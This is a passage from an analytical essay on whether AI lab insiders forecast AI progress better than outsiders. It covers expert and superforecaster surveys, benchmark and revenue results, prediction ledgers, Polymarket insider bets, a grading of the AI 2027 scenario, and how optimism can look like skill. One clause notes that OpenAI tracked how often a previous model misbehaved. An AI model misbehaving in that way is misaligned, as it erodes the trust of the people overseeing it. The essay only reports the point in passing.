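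Only 20 of the 339 experts (6%) worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Under a broader definition covering ten labs, 18% of the people invited worked at a top lab, but only 8% of those who answered did. Murphy and colleagues gave the lab employees' answers extra weight to make up for this. Weighting can't recover the views of the people who declined, and they may include those with the most to keep confidential.

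The paper compares experts by field (computer science, industry, economics and policy) and finds small differences that are rarely significant. It does not compare them by employer, and 20 people would be too few to reveal a modest advantage. If every expert answered the same questions, lab employees would have to beat the others by about 0.45 standard deviations for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. That is 2.5 times the largest gap between groups in the 2022 tournament.

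The median expert in 2025 expected much slower progress than lab leaders did. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, which best matched some of the leaders' claims. They were predicting what the average panellist would say in 2030 about how fast AI had progressed, so the figure is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first account of the result for this reason, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

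Some of the panel's forecasts already look too slow. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. The experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May and gave a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, close to both medians with more than seven months of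 the year left.

Anthropic had announced Mythos 13 days before the survey opened, so outsiders as well as staff could have guessed that 1.5 hours was out of date. Anthropic's staff had known for two months how good the model was, but that doesn't explain the panel's error.

By that spring, superforecasters no longer expected a model that can reliably do eight-hour tasks to arrive later than experts did. Their median date was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They apparently started from a cautious assumption in 2022 and were willing to change it.

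### One year of forecasts by 421 people

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI reports that most of them came from the site's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The results don't separate lab employees from other respondents, so the survey is best seen as a test of well-informed people who mostly expect fast progress.

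| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; an expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
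| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did better than a forecast of "no change" on every row except the last, although only narrowly on SWE-bench. They underestimated revenue the most. The $4.7 billion they started from was several months old, but even tripling the more accurate figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

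The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings under its 2023 policy:

| Danger | Change | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

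On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, about the same as always forecasting 50%. OpenAI's employees should have had an advantage in forecasting the ratings because their company chose them, and some employees may have known that it was considering dropping persuasion. Many respondents underestimated the Cybench score partly because they thought labs would be reluctant to publish evidence that their models were good at hacking. People inside a lab would have had a better idea of what it planned to publish.

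One episode suggests roughly how much early knowledge of a single model can improve a forecast. In December 2024, while people were still answering the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the news cut the error by around two thirds. OpenAI staff who already knew the score could have made the better forecast earlier than anyone else, but they lost that advantage when the company announced it.

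The survey is also one of the few sources with evidence on calibration. Some respondents gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across all seven numerical questions, about 77% of these ranges did, close to the ideal 80%. On revenue, only 58% did. Everyone answered the same seven questions, so their results could have been much better or worse in a different year. The labs almost never publish ranges with their own forecasts, so their calibration can't be compared with that of the respondents.

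### Were lab leaders the closest?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected the slowest progress, and that AI experts had done better but still expected too little. For the most part, only company leaders had expected too much, and "only a little". Todd thinks someone would have done well by assuming that leaders' six-month predictions would come true in six to 18 months.

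His strongest evidence that outsiders expected progress to be too slow comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem was around 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, an outsider who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, had given a breakthrough of this kind only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

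The conclusion about lab leaders is harder to check. Superforecasters gave numbers for benchmarks and revenue, while chief executives mostly made loose statements about coding and human-level AI, so the two groups' forecasts can't be scored the same way. Todd's range is also wide, since an event promised within six months that arrives after 18 has taken three times as long. Amodei's claim about 90% of code fits the slow end of the range only if it applies to Anthropic alone, not the whole industry. Musk's predictions that AI would be smarter than any human don't fit the range.

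Leaders also look worse on economic questions. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little visible effect on GDP and employment by 2026. Altman's suggestion that agents might materially change companies' output in 2025 was mostly wrong. A comparison based mainly on benchmarks and revenue will favour people who expected fast progress, because those measures moved fastest.

Todd attributes his errors to how he extrapolated progress, not to a lack of secret information. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the two trends. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but models passed that level a year early. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By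 the end of 2025, he had corrected both mistakes and was forecasting better. Lab employees may have had better reasons to expect the faster trend to continue, since they knew what their colleagues were working on, but anyone could see the trend in public data.

### Why prediction ledgers are so much harsher

Several websites keep lists of famous AI predictions, and lab leaders look very inaccurate on most of them. The AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026. Three of them came from Amodei, Altman and Musk, and all three were marked as missed. Todd and the ledger can both have the facts right even though their conclusions differ this much.

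Assessments of insiders' forecasts differ partly because they treat lateness differently. Suppose a chief executive predicts that five things will happen within six months, and they happen after 5, 8, 11, 14 and 18 months. If only events that met the deadline count, the executive was right about one of the five. Measured by speed, the events took 11 months on average, nearly twice as long as predicted. A sceptic who said that none of them would happen within two years was wrong about all five.

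Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* states the strict rule that "a later arrival would not make the original deadline correct". This rule is right for scoring a dated forecast, because otherwise people could name any date they liked. But for some decisions, the length of the delay matters more than whether the forecast was correct. A government that needs safeguards in place by June should care whether a model arrives by June, while someone choosing a university course mainly needs to know whether the change is two years away or twenty.

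Some older predictions were late by decades. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes them alongside people whose forecasts were off by far less.

The other reason is selection. The Archive has only two categories, "falsified" and "open", so it has no place for predictions that came true. Keenable's list contains only missed deadlines, and Musk made six of its 44 statements. Neither can be used to work out how often lab leaders are right. The AI Forecast Ledger includes hits, but its selection favors the loudest claims. Suppose leaders make 100 predictions and get half of them right. If a ledger includes half the misses but only a tenth of the hits, it will contain 25 misses and 5 hits, and the leaders will seem to be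 right 17% of the time.

The samples are also tiny. Zero hits out of three is compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, by the same calculation used for jailbreak tests with no successes.

Lists of failed AI hype leave out most of the failed predictions made by sceptics. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been* grades the claims of a widely cited sceptic. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said its turn to AI was a sign of desperation. In 2025 Meta's revenue grew by 22% to $201 billion, and its operating profit grew by 20%. If the lists included claims like this, lab leaders would look better by comparison, although they would still have missed their own deadlines.

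The State of AI Report avoids most of the selection problem because it grades everything it predicts. Its outside forecasters score 57% if a partly correct prediction counts as half, and 45% on their latest ten. They have done better at predicting the technology and its builders' actions than deals and governments. They avoid safe predictions, so their score can't be compared directly with anyone else's.

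### Bets on release dates

Insiders should have their clearest advantage on questions that their own company decides, such as when it will release a model. Some may already be using that advantage on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The Information reported in December 2025 that a handful of accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of these accounts made more than $13,000 between them.

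This kind of edge can be very large. Suppose the market puts the chance of a release by Saturday at 20%, and an employee who has seen the launch plan puts it at 95%. If the release happens, the employee beats the market by log₂(0.95/0.20), or 2.2 bits. That is more than the experts' advantage on any AI question in the 2022 tournament.

But winning bets don't prove that insiders placed them. People noticed these accounts after they had won, and in a busy market some accounts will win by chance. Well-connected outsiders also hear rumours of releases.

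Prosecutors have brought a stronger case over private search data. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reports that US authorities accused a Google employee of making more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people were searching for on Google. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* calls the allegations novel. The engineer asked the court to dismiss the charges in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

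If the accusations are true, access to a company's records gave insiders an advantage on questions about those records. This isn't much of a test of forecasting, because someone who has seen the answer doesn't need to predict it. OpenAI had a similar advantage with GPT-5.4, because it knew how often the previous model had misbehaved. Neither case is evidence that insiders are better at predicting what a model will be able to do in two years.

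Insiders who place large bets also tend to lose their advantage, because their bets move the market's odds, which everyone else can see. According to The Information, more companies are making sure their insider trading rules cover these markets. If employees obey, the odds on AI releases should become less informative.

### A former insider's scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate first programming and then AI research by the end of 2027. Its co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who was an insider until he left OpenAI in mid-2024, and Eli Lifland, a superforecaster. The scenario is much easier to grade than most chief executives' remarks because it contains many specific numbers.

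Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded *AI 2027* themselves in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimating in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If *AI 2027* says that something will take 12 months and it takes 16, the pace is 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%.

The rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up. The August estimate left out the scenario's benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, where *AI 2027* predicted 85% and the best model scored 74.5%. The figure also depends on the method of averaging. In February, the average over individual predictions was already 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the lower figure because they thought averaging by category was wiser.

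*AI 2027* erred in both directions. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic had about $65 billion. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by the middle of 2026, which had not happened by August. The forecasters consider their prediction of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

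This is a good record for such an aggressive scenario. At 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, six months of predicted progress takes about seven to nine months, which is much narrower than Todd's range of six to 18 months for company leaders. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast better than the leaders. But Kokotajlo had lacked access to OpenAI's models and plans for most of a year when the scenario came out.

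His earlier record also suggests that his skill did not come from inside access. A year before OpenAI hired him, he wrote a blog post that tried to predict the next several years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the post now reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of those years.

The scenario, however, describes the path its authors considered most likely. Such a path tends to come earlier than a median forecast, because many things can cause long delays and few can make progress much faster. Lifland's median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030. Readers who took 2027 as the authors' median would have thought them more confident in fast progress than they were.

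### Skill or a lean towards fast progress?

Lab employees might have forecast well in recent years simply because they expected a lot from AI and it improved quickly. People who doubt that AI will matter are unlikely to work at a frontier lab. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field.

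An invented example shows how such a lean can look like skill. Nina and Omar each forecast 100 advances in AI. Nina can't tell which are likelier, so she gives each one a 70% chance. Omar gives an 80% chance to the 50 he thinks likely and 20% to the 50 he thinks unlikely.

| Kind of year | Omar's likely events that happen | Omar's unlikely events that happen | Nina's Brier score | Omar's Brier score |
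|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 48 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Medium | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Slow | 18 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Omar can always tell the more likely advances from the less likely ones, and in a medium year he is perfectly calibrated. Nina still beats him in a fast year. If we had seen only the fast year, we would have concluded she was the better forecaster.

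Including questions where progress was slow helps distinguish skill from optimism. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for benchmarks but did not score better than the others, even though AI improved quickly in 2025. They scored slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance.

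A tendency to forecast too high can't explain all of the labs' record, because some of their forecasts were too low. OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" from AI in 2026, and its staff badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. The tendency also can't explain the advantage OpenAI's staff had before the o3 announcement, which came from knowing a particular fact.

The claim that insiders are better calibrated than outsiders is a separate one, and there is almost no evidence for it. Testing it would require probabilities from lab employees on many questions, including some where progress turned out to be slow. Chief executives rarely give probabilities, and LEAP, which does collect them, has too few lab employees.

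Even if insiders forecast the next year better than outsiders, their longer forecasts might not be more reliable. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks from AI and other dangers. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human-level AI, so a forecaster's calibration on that question is very hard to judge.
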